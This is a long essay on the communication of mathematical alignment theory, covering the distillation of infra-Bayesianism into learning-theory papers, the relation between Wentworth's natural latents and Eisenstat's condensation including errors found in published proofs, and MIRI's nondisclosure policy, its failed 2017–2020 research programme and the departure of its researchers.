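In 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski advertised in *Job Offering* for someone to help communicate the theory. He had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the existing write-ups and was tempted to conclude that almost everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to apply the ideas in his own research. Applicants had to be able to understand all the mathematics, which meant topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis.

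The replies show the difficulty readers had. One had searched online and still could not say in words what an inframeasure was. A mathematician who had given up on the posts said it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time to learn without already knowing it. Another person gave a clear explanation in plain words, but wrote "[reasons i am forgetting]" in place of why you can't simply update every distribution in the set. According to a later comment, the advertisement did lead to a hire.

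Thomas Larsen's distillation followed in May 2022. Appel had been planning a "living textbook" that he would keep up to date, but he came to prefer exercises that would let readers reinvent much of the theory themselves. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) appeared that September, with exercises for people who wanted to become proficient enough to develop their own proofs.

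A group of research fellows mentored by Appel also made a beginners' video series that year, *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*. They first spent a combined 400 hours or so learning the theory, equal to ten weeks of full-time work for one person. The break-even example in the previous section allowed 400 hours for a distiller whose author had left, but the fellows needed about that long even though they could ask Appel, one of the theory's inventors.

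More explanations appeared in 2023, and someone offered a $500 bounty for one in the language of game theory. One writer produced a 28-page redistillation that replaced much of the original notation, and told readers it was an advantage not to have studied the original closely. When a reader later asked for a short, plain introduction as well, the writer doubted that it still made sense, because the foundations had "been changed a bunch". Another explainer, writing for readers with high-school mathematics, introduced a new symbol for a quantity closely related to b and admitted in a footnote that almost nobody else used it.

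Kosoy recorded lectures for a group of trainee researchers in early 2024 (*Video Lectures on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda*). The most complete replacement for the original posts is Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). Gelb devotes the first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, to motivation and the second to ordinary reinforcement learning. The third and fourth parts use only credal sets, so a reader can learn what it means for an infra-Bayesian agent to learn before meeting anything like b. The fifth and last part introduces objects that go beyond credal sets, which Gelb needs for Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Gelb also reworked some of the original arguments in more detail in a separate proof section.

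A note at the top of the 2020 introduction now advises newcomers to read Gelb instead, because the original "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy". The posts remain the only source for some results, so anyone who needs those still has to learn the obsolete notation.

### The same ideas in learning theorists' terms

While others were explaining infra-Bayesianism to alignment researchers, Kosoy began writing for learning theorists. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) started as a master's thesis and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown payoffs, as a gambler chooses among slot machines. Kosoy replaced the probability distribution behind each arm with a credal set.

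Dylan Foster and colleagues developed a theory that measures how hard a decision problem is to learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended it to hypotheses that allow a set of distributions. For one type of reinforcement learning, the paper reduced the growth of the agent's losses over T episodes from T^(2/3) to √T, although its algorithm is not computationally efficient. The Conference on Learning Theory published the paper. The announcement on the forum where the 2020 posts appeared was titled *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and explained "robust" as another word for infra-Bayesian.

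Kosoy and Pathak published the latest of these papers in October 2026, and the prefix "infra-" is absent from its main text. In each round of what they call a robust bandit, the learner chooses an arm, an adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome. Regret is the difference between what the learner earns and what the best arm would have guaranteed to someone who knew the true hypothesis:

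R_T = T·V* − E[total reward],

where V* is the guaranteed value of the best arm in each round. If the best arm is a bet on heads with the coin from 0.4 to 0.6, V* is 0.4.

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about √T for a version in which hypotheses are linear constraints on the average outcome. They had proved a bound of T^(2/3) largely by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their notes. They also show that a well-known problem, the stochastic linear bandit, is a special case of theirs. A lower bound of order √T from 2008 therefore applies, and no algorithm can do much better than theirs. Readers who know the bandit literature can follow this step in a few lines, which they could not do with the 2020 vocabulary.

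Learning theorists can evidently read this work now, since they reviewed and published two of these papers. It is less clear that they have started using it, because Kosoy is an author of all three. The closest sign that they have is a 2026 paper by Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David, in which each hypothesis gives a set of correct answers and the learner may guess any of them. Kosoy and Pathak say that robust bandits model exactly this situation in the bandit setting. An earlier overlap is a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on zero-sum games, which the commenter who credited Gilboa and Schmeidler said could count as a result about infra-Bayesian decision processes.

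None of the three papers needs b. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) kept the constant in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, and built what they describe as the first working proof of concept, nearly six years after the original posts. Their agent stores only the corner points of its set of pairs, which are enough to find every worst case. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. These are very small problems, with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, but the project shows that people other than the inventors can use the full theory. One of the fifteen authors mentored the other fourteen.

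### Notation, mathematics or motivation

Nobody has measured why readers gave up, and the comments came from people interested enough to try. The evidence still suggests that different obstacles stopped different readers.

The notation was heavy. The original posts include a thirty-entry list of symbols, with advice to keep it open in a second browser tab, and g and λ each have two meanings. The 28-page redistillation was written partly because its writer found some of the notation unclear or missing. Yet the central definition takes only a paragraph to translate, and translating it doesn't explain why b is there. For alignment researchers, who mostly didn't know the standard terms either, notation was probably the smallest of the three obstacles. It mattered more for specialists in imprecise probability and learning theory, who already knew the concepts and could have skipped much of the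 work. The 2020 introduction mentioned imprecise probability in its opening summary, but this was little use without a translation of its terms into the standard ones.

The mathematics was the larger obstacle for alignment researchers. Demski and Shimi both had personal or professional reasons to persist, yet both reported gaps in their understanding. Much of this difficulty was avoidable. Shimi could remove most of the functional analysis by assuming finitely many outcomes, and Gelb could teach learnability with credal sets alone. Kosoy and Appel had started from the most general version, and they probably did not need all of it. In the 2022 discussion, one of them questioned whether a good update rule mattered as much in practice as good learning algorithms, and said it was unclear how general infradistributions had to be.

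Motivation is harder to judge, because the original posts contained a good deal of it, including the example of COPY and REVERSE HEADS in the first post. Even so, a reader who had repeatedly tried and failed to get into the theory described it as keeping a set of distributions, discarding the impossible ones and choosing by the worst case. This reader suspected that something was missing but didn't know what, and the example would have supplied it. The posts gave busy mathematicians no reason to start reading, such as a theorem about a problem they already cared about; the bandit papers provide such a theorem.

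In the papers since 2024, Kosoy and Appel changed the vocabulary, but they also dropped b, left out Newcomb's problem and chose questions that learning theorists were already asking. The papers therefore don't prove that the change of vocabulary was enough on its own. Most of the people who have learned the whole theory well enough to teach it or build with it had help from someone who already knew it, much like the laser builders in Collins's study.

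## Natural abstractions and condensation: two formalisms for one question

Kosoy and Appel partly rebuilt an existing field. John Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat have instead each built a new formalism, and the two address nearly the same question: which concepts would any good reasoner arrive at? A mind very unlike ours that studied a gas would probably arrive at something like temperature, because the gas is hard to predict without it. It is much less obvious that such a mind would also arrive at "tree" or "window". Alignment researchers care because people can't easily tell an AI system what to protect if it has no concept of the thing.

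"Natural abstractions" is Wentworth's term for the concepts that many different minds would share, and natural latents are his current mathematical description of them. Eisenstat calls his theory condensation.

### What two batches of die rolls share

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post on Wentworth's theory, gives the example of a biased die that is rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches of rolls are X₁ and X₂, and the die's bias is Λ. The bias is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what they do observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call such a variable natural if it meets two conditions.

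One condition is mediation. For someone who knows the bias, seeing one batch is no help in predicting the other:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

The other is redundancy. Either batch is enough on its own to work out the bias:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here H is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the bias after seeing a batch, and ε is a small number.

Mediation requires the bias to be specified precisely, but redundancy limits how precisely it can be specified. If the die shows a six 30% of the time, the share of sixes in a batch will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of that. One batch can't determine the bias to ten decimal places, so redundancy fails at that precision. Either batch can easily show that sixes come up too often, but mediation fails if that is all the latent specifies, because the first batch still helps predict how many sixes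 the second will contain. The bias is a natural latent only at some precision in between, and with two rolls instead of 2,000, no precision satisfies both conditions.

The main theorem is that any variable meeting the mediation condition determines any variable meeting the redundancy condition. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the rolls but think about them in different terms. If Alice's variable is natural, and Bob's accounts for everything that links the two batches, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, so his terms could in principle be translated into hers.

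No condition weaker than redundancy would give Alice this guarantee. Bob might have no concept of bias and simply memorise the first batch. That is a clumsy way to account for the link between the batches, but it satisfies mediation, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's variable is a function of X₁. Bob might instead memorise the second batch, so her variable must also be a function of X₂. Redundancy consists of these two requirements.

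Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating diagrams of arrows. A reader who wanted to understand it better proved it again in the standard notation of information theory, in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, and needed only a few lines of algebra. If Λ is the mediating variable and Λ′ the redundant one, the theorem comes down to

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂),

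where I is the information that the batches still share once Λ is known. When both conditions hold exactly, everything on the right is zero, so Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′.

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and Λ′ is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ on average. Their version of the bound guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, and they set the tighter bound of 0.058 as an exercise. In the reader's notation, the exercise takes one step, because the first batch leaves no uncertainty about its own majority. The reader acknowledges that the diagrams have the different advantage of letting users work directly with causal structure.

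Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether their concepts will carry over into future paradigms. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it.

### Sorting information into notebooks

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains Eisenstat's theory by imagining an information desk. The clerks look everything up in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. Demski counts only the amount of text the clerk has to fetch as a burden, not storage or thinking.

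Demski mentions notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fluid mechanics needs 100 pages of its own, population dynamics needs 80, and both need the same 50 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluid mechanics | Pages fetched for population dynamics | Pages fetched for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
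| One notebook for everything | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the shared pages | 150 | 130 | 280 |
| Three notebooks, one of them for the shared pages | 150 | 130 | 230 |

Ordinary data compression minimizes only the total size, so it doesn't favor three notebooks over one. But the three notebooks do at least as well as the alternatives in every column, so they are the best choice whatever visitors tend to ask. Differential equations get their own notebook because two subjects share them. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes compression as mashing all the information together and condensation as sorting it into droplets, only a few of which are needed for a typical question.

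Eisenstat's 2025 paper replaces the notebooks with latent variables and measures their size by entropy. A clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones too, so each variable adds only the entropy that remains once the more general ones are known. The total is at least the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same material nearly perfectly, their variables approximately correspond.

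Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Demski also finds the rule for fetching notebooks rather artificial, and hard to justify except by its results.

### Where the theories agree and differ

Eisenstat noted that the motivation for condensation resembled Wentworth's. In March 2026, Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang became the first to work out how the mathematics was related. They showed how to turn a natural latent into a simple condensation. The natural latent goes into a notebook with every tag, and each observation gets a notebook for its own details. There are no other notebooks. For the two batches of rolls, the notebook with every tag contains the bias and the other two contain the particular rolls. Wentworth's theory leaves out those particulars, since each appears in only one batch.

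Getting a natural latent from a condensation is harder. For any group of observations in a condensation, Gillen and Chiang combine all the variables that contribute to more than one of those observations. The result is a weaker kind of natural latent. All but one of the observations are enough to recover it, though a single observation may not be. It is a full natural latent only if nearly everything that any of the observations share is common to all of them.

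*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives an example where this fails. Someone draws many biased dice from a bag, and each observation is the total of two dice. Every die affects several totals, but none affects them all, so no single shared variable can describe the dice. In a condensation, each die's bias can have its own variable, tagged with the totals it contributed to.

Gillen and Chiang also found that one of Wentworth's results, that two natural latents of the same observations determine each other, is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. The more general theorem has a weaker conclusion about each variable, since Bob may need both his corresponding variable and all the more general ones above it to work out one of Alice's.

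Wentworth and Eisenstat disagree about what such results mean. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain how reasoners come to share concepts without assuming there is one. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this disagreement, since condensation also gives conditions under which one set of variables is correct.

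Even people who wanted to build on condensation had to restate it first. One researcher wrote a version for strings of symbols and proved two concrete cases of the main theorem because the indices in the general proof were hard to track. A reader found this "much easier to think about" than the graphs in Eisenstat's talks. Another replied that they had separately been drafting a version that mostly matched. Eisenstat says that he has defined almost perfect condensation, a central concept, somewhat differently in different places, and that there is no good reference for it yet.

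### Two months of writing and 36 hours of questions

Explaining the work was slow for Wentworth too. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), an appeal for people to do such explaining, he reports that he published one of his posts about two months after he had the rough mathematics. In that post he argued that two of his earlier definitions of abstraction were equivalent. He didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting. Two months of full-time work would be about 350 hours, but he doesn't say how much of the time he spent writing.

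Nate Soares of MIRI was about as well prepared as a reader could be, having independently hoped for such a theory years earlier. He questioned Wentworth throughout a shared journey of about 36 hours, and they also corresponded at length. Soares still could not make sense of much of the mathematics. In 2023 he gave up on digesting it fully and published what he had, calling it a "half-assed review".

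Soares concentrated on a theorem about the information that survives when someone repeatedly discards one variable and redraws it based on the others. He thought he had a counterexample, but learned from Wentworth that it broke a condition he hadn't known about. He then learned that the theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and found that the infinite case could differ from the limit of the finite ones. He asked how the theorem could explain a concept like "window" when there are only finitely many windows. So his difficulty was partly a gap in the theory, which better writing would have revealed sooner but could not have fixed. He thought the theorem was probably true and perhaps repairable, but he wasn't hopeful enough to try to repair it himself.

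Soares had more success disputing a smaller claim, that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market may pass up a guaranteed gain. He reduced it to an example with two people. Someone offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and later offers the reverse. Each vetoes the trade that costs them $1, although accepting both would leave each $2 better off. Soares objected that sufficiently capable people would accept both trades or settle up between themselves. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, although Soares's first few attempts to explain the point, in abstract terms, had failed.

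### The 2023 reconstruction

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published a much more thorough account in 2023, which Soares thought better than his own overall. They met Wentworth to confirm that they had understood him and showed him a draft. Much of the work was sorting out what he was claiming. They divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine claims, which made it easier to see which ones a theorem supported. They also wrote the first full statements and proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had published as sketches about a year and a half earlier.

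One of these, the Telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Far enough along the chain, the information that remains about the start stops changing. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly small summary. Jenner, Lang and Chan pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary, and holds even for a chain that passes on all of its information.

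Wentworth had also hoped to connect the other theorem to redundant information, and mentioned a proof in a 2022 public update. He told the three privately that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the statement was also false. People who had read only his earlier posts could not have known this until the reconstruction appeared.

Several other gaps remained. The claims about redundancy still had only rough arguments behind them, and after almost two years there had been no major experiments. Two objections went deeper:

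- The definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions contain redundant information. A physicist could equally describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the redundancy can disappear.
- Information theory ignores how hard it is to extract information. A securely encrypted message may contain everything in the original, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Two minds could therefore have the same abstractions, by Wentworth's definitions, with no practical way to translate between them.

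Wentworth "totally" agreed with the objection about extracting information and the objection that his theorems concerned infinite limits, and said he was already working on both. He admitted he had been overexcited when he made one of his stronger claims. He disagreed about the choice of variables because he thought the local structure of the universe strongly favours some ways of dividing it up. He also defended his informality, arguing that researchers should add formal detail only once they know the right formalism, and that academics put too much effort into making their work defensible.

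That is a reasonable policy for exploration, and it fits the earlier argument that a theory with few readers may not be worth polishing. But his readers hadn't known he was following it. One of the three replied that he hadn't realised from the posts that Wentworth meant his results as sketches of theorems still to come, and that most of them had suggested much of the theory was finished. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

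Natural latents, which Wentworth presented later that year, handle finite cases and approximation. He had started on the problem before the critics published, so this work was not entirely due to them. One of the critics later doubted that the reconstruction had been very useful, because people were discussing natural abstractions less by then. Another reader kept returning to it because it was the first single post that let them explain Wentworth's work to others.

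### Errors in the later proofs

Natural latents come in a strict kind, which each observation determines, and a looser kind that allows some randomness. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof that the strict kind exists whenever the looser kind does, and spent most of four months on the problem themselves. They published a proof in 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward".

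Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they report that they found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours, then spent several days making sure of it.

Gillen had already been suspicious of a related argument, commenting under Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) that the first part "feels like magic". Wentworth and Lorell had ignored the later terms of a series, reasoning that they would become negligible as two distributions grew closer together. But they also let the probabilities themselves shrink at the same rate, so one of those terms did not shrink. Lorell (2025) acknowledged the error that October and proved a similar result with a different measure of approximation. A new proof of the bounty result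 followed in August 2026, a year after the first.

### Was the second formalism a waste?

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists both theories under one agenda and estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. For a group that small, a second formalism takes considerable effort. Gillen helped find the error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, co-wrote the comparison of the two theories, and commented on a draft of Eisenstat's research directions. Without him, much of this checking might not have happened.

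The second formalism provided some evidence that the first was on the right track. Wentworth started from the information that remains relevant far away, while Demski's explanation of condensation starts from how efficiently questions can be answered. Both identify a die's bias as what its rolls share, and one theorem turned out to be a special case of another. This agreement would be surprising if either theory were merely a product of its author's definitions.

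The agreement between the two theories is a limited check on either one, though. Both use the same branch of mathematics, and the deeper objections from 2023 apply to both. Eisenstat's theorem also assumes that people already agree on which variables to explain, and Demski acknowledges that condensation ignores how much computation is needed. Agreement between the theories is no evidence that their shared assumptions are harmless. Gillen and Harwood found the errors in Wentworth and Lorell's proofs by working through one theory line by line, not by comparing it with the other.

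Condensation's main contribution was to cover cases that natural latents cannot, such as the bag of dice. The comparison that made this clear appeared only about four months after Demski's explanation. Eisenstat has since begun work on when his theorem applies and on how almost perfect condensation relates to the original idea of retrieval cost. For background, he refers readers to posts by Demski, by Gillen and Chiang, and by others, and he asks anyone making a serious attempt at the open problems to contact him.

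## MIRI's unpublished research and the departure of its researchers

Kosoy, Appel and Wentworth published their theories and then found that few people could use them. MIRI, where Eisenstat works, announced in November 2018 that it would not publish most of its research. Under this policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default", it would usually release a result only if it expected a particular benefit to safety.

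Few research groups have explained as fully as MIRI why they would stop publishing their research. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step would be useful at least for generating data on the policy's effects. Eight years later there is some data, but most of the information that would help judge the policy is still unpublished.

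### The argument for staying private

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described MIRI's aim in *2018 Update*, an essay he wrote with colleagues, as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, he wrote that at ten he was as confused about infinity as the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned concepts worked out since then, although he was a worse mathematician than those of 1700. He thought that people were still confused in this way about words like "optimization", and that they needed better concepts before they could safely direct a powerful AI system.

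Soares argued that half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders. His example was Michael Faraday, who discovered many electrical and magnetic effects in the nineteenth century. In Soares's account, Faraday could convey the intuition behind them only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell expressed it in a few equations. Most practical scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's papers had so far done outsiders little good. Machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, and people who had read the papers often misunderstood what MIRI was trying to do.

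Soares also thought that explaining ideas interferes with forming them. People working alone or far from others have often done the early work in a science. He suggested that isolation let them slowly find a new way to divide up their subject, without repeatedly translating it into everyone else's language. He did not consider this a major reason on its own.

Another concern was that MIRI's insights might help someone build dangerous AI. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error can be. It makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, and its inventors could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can. Soares could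 not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, so he favoured long delays before releasing them.

This worry affected the research itself. MIRI's researchers noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a lengthy procedure. These reports are the only evidence Soares gives for the effect, but David Manheim, who commented on the essay, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where separating what people think about from what they discuss also has drawbacks.

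Soares offered all this in support of a single policy, but only the fear of misuse is a reason to keep research secret. A group that just wants to save time can stop writing papers, put its rough notes on a website and ignore questions about them, but if it fears what others might do with its ideas, it has to hide the notes, even if this slows its research. The argument about thinking freely mixes the two motives, because secrecy saves time mostly by relieving a worry about safety. Researchers who were sure their ideas were harmless would gain little from secrecy, except relief from wondering how their work looked to other people.

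### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial costs:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and find out who worked well together.
- Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from MIRI's insights as they arose.
- Visitors and remote colleagues could offer less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and have social costs.

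MIRI hoped to make up for some of the recruitment problem, partly through workshops and internships. Soares was not very worried about the lost benefit to researchers elsewhere, and he expected MIRI to suffer the remaining drawbacks in full. He regretted that the policy would make it harder to work with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. The list does not cover what would happen to the research if it failed or if the people doing it left.

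Bensinger (2018) shared the essay on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and some of the replies came from people these drawbacks would affect. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on ways to limit an AI system's impact and keep it open to correction, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, although he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Donald Hobson was concerned about future recruits. He said that someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to start thinking along the right lines now, and would read even rough scraps if MIRI posted them once it was confident they were safe. His suggestion addresses the shortage of time without changing the safety precautions.

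Ben Pace defended the policy. He thought it was a very bad strategy for building up a field but a sensible one for a group that only wanted to make progress. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who had gained confidence from three years of working alone. Another commenter saw a benefit in having separate teams. NASA has sometimes had three teams write the same software independently, so that the spacecraft can follow the majority if one version has a bug. But this only works if something compares the versions, and outsiders could not compare their ideas with MIRI's.

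### What Maxwell could read

Faraday is an awkward model for a policy of not publishing, because he published his work. Soares himself says that Maxwell arrived at his formal description by reading it. The main source was *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, a series of papers that Faraday began publishing in the 1830s and later collected in three volumes. Physicists managed without his laboratory diary, which was not printed until the 1930s. Faraday used almost no mathematics, which put off some mathematically trained readers, but his papers were available to anyone who wanted to try them.

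So Faraday did not need to know in advance who could formalise his ideas, and Maxwell, who later did, was born in the year Faraday began the series. Under MIRI's policy, anyone who could formalise its notes had to be on the staff already, or MIRI had to recognise that person and decide to share the notes. Later improvements also depended on publication. Oliver Heaviside reworked Maxwell's published theory in the 1880s and was largely responsible for the compact form of Maxwell's equations.

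Soares also mentioned Archimedes, who solved some calculus problems about two thousand years before anyone developed a general method. This example helps his case even less. Archimedes explained in writing how he found some of his results, but scholars lost track of the text until 1906, so the inventors of calculus worked without it.

The comparison with Faraday does support the more modest claim that inventors need not spend their time making half-formed ideas clear to everybody. Faraday left the equations to others, but he shared his ideas with them.

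### The programme of 2017 to 2020

Most of what is publicly known about the private research comes from a few paragraphs in Soares's essay. The research grew out of ideas that Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Benya Fallenstein had developed separately. Fallenstein had started the predecessor to this research about three years earlier.

Engineers build most current AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge number of values in small steps that reduce a measured error. The resulting system may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted entirely new foundations for optimization that were as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start, though it did not expect them to compete on speed or efficiency. It also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early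 AI. In addition, it ran computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had put into software before.

The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that checks the type of every expression (a number, say, or a list of numbers) before the program runs. They often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the mathematics behind these checks, in which a type can also represent a statement and a program of that type is a proof of it. The checks gave the researchers clear feedback, because code either passed or failed, but passing could not show that they had modelled the right problem.

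Soares believed the new approach could make good use of strong engineers from many backgrounds, whereas MIRI's earlier work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Recruits to the most exciting projects had to be in Berkeley. He said that nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and that MIRI expected the new policy to speed up its work significantly.

A year later MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. That December, MIRI (2020) announced that its leaders were turning to other plans. Soares said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, and MIRI spent about $7.4 million in total in 2020.

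Soares and others still had some hope for the underlying theory, and a few people tried to rescue the projects. Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive, later wrote that MIRI kept supporting this research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

### Why outsiders cannot explain the failure

Soares was uncertain whether to blame MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Other people could, in principle, help to find out. If MIRI had implemented a good theory badly, a different team might succeed with it. If the theory was flawed, a critic might find the mistake, much as Gillen and Harwood did with Wentworth and Lorell's proof. If the subject was too hard, people taking other routes to the same goal might get stuck in similar places. But all of these checks require a description of the theory or of where the work got stuck, and MIRI does not appear to have released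 either one, or the software.

Without such a description, critics had to guess what they were criticising. Charlie Steiner, a commenter in 2018, doubted that any alternative to neural networks could stay simple, because a system that recognises cats has to be complicated whatever its design. He wondered whether a design could divide the complexity into nested parts small enough for a person to understand. MIRI may have tried that or had a better answer.

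The announcement also suggests a fourth explanation. Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive. By that standard, a theory that took another thirty years would have failed even if it was correct.

Later remarks have not settled the matter. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, said he thought an ambitious research push by many people had been the right bet, but that it produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the programme that began in 2017 or a different effort. Sabien was answering a potential donor who wanted a list of MIRI's recent outputs and spending. For projects too dangerous to describe, the donor suggested listing the hours worked and whether each project was still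 active. MIRI had predicted this problem with donors, but Sabien said that fear of helping AI development was not why it published no complete list. He said MIRI prefers donors who will pay for unusual experiments without a full justification of each.

Both of the original motives could explain why MIRI has not described the failed work. If only the implementation was wrong, the theory might still help someone build dangerous AI. If the theory itself was wrong, publishing it would probably be safer, but writing it up would take time while MIRI was looking for new plans.

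It is also unclear whether privacy made the research faster. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote in August 2024 that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He thought this slowed it significantly, though he knew that some people at MIRI disagreed. He was also somewhat burned out on secrecy, because he had never learned how a good enough result was supposed to affect the world. Demski had just lost his job at MIRI, which may have influenced his view, but he had also worked under the policy for nearly six years. Soares had reported in 2018 that the policy was already helping. Neither of them had a comparable public programme to compare it with, and although MIRI gave up partly because progress was slow, this does not show that secrecy was the cause.

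### Who left and who stayed

MIRI's research staff was changing as the programme began. According to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI had taken on Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski as full-time researchers. Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left.

More people left when MIRI changed course in 2020. MIRI did not name them and said only that they had been working on the private programme and that it was moving away from research they were particularly suited to. Of everyone who has left MIRI, they are the most likely to have taken unpublished knowledge with them.

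The agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, also left MIRI at the end of June 2024. By then, MIRI had put policy and communication ahead of research. Bourgon explained that MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings than they expected. One colleague disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's statement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided it made more sense to part ways.

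Discussions about this decision took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024, and he then had to look for jobs and grants. He still had no funding in August, so he asked readers for monthly donations. He planned to write more for the public and to open more of his research calls to anyone interested. His two explanations of condensation followed in 2025 and 2026.

In May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page still listed Eisenstat and Fallenstein as researchers, and Soares and Yudkowsky among the leaders. Garrabrant was no longer listed, and of the four researchers hired in 2017, only Eisenstat was. He published his paper on condensation while MIRI was concentrating on policy, which shows that its research did not end with the agent foundations team. Outsiders could easily miss this, because his MIRI biography, *Sam Eisenstat*, still lists logical uncertainty as his current work and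 does not mention condensation.

### AFFINE

When the agent foundations team left MIRI, a supporter tried to find one organization that could host its members legally and financially. They had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda. AFFINE, a project involving some of the same people, has become mainly a training program for newcomers.

AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) requested $179,520 for a month-long seminar, which a private funder agreed to cover in February 2026. The seminar began at the end of April in a chateau in the Czech countryside, with thirty participants. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors. Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, had mentored AFFINE's creator, Mateusz Bagiński, on a fellowship in 2024.

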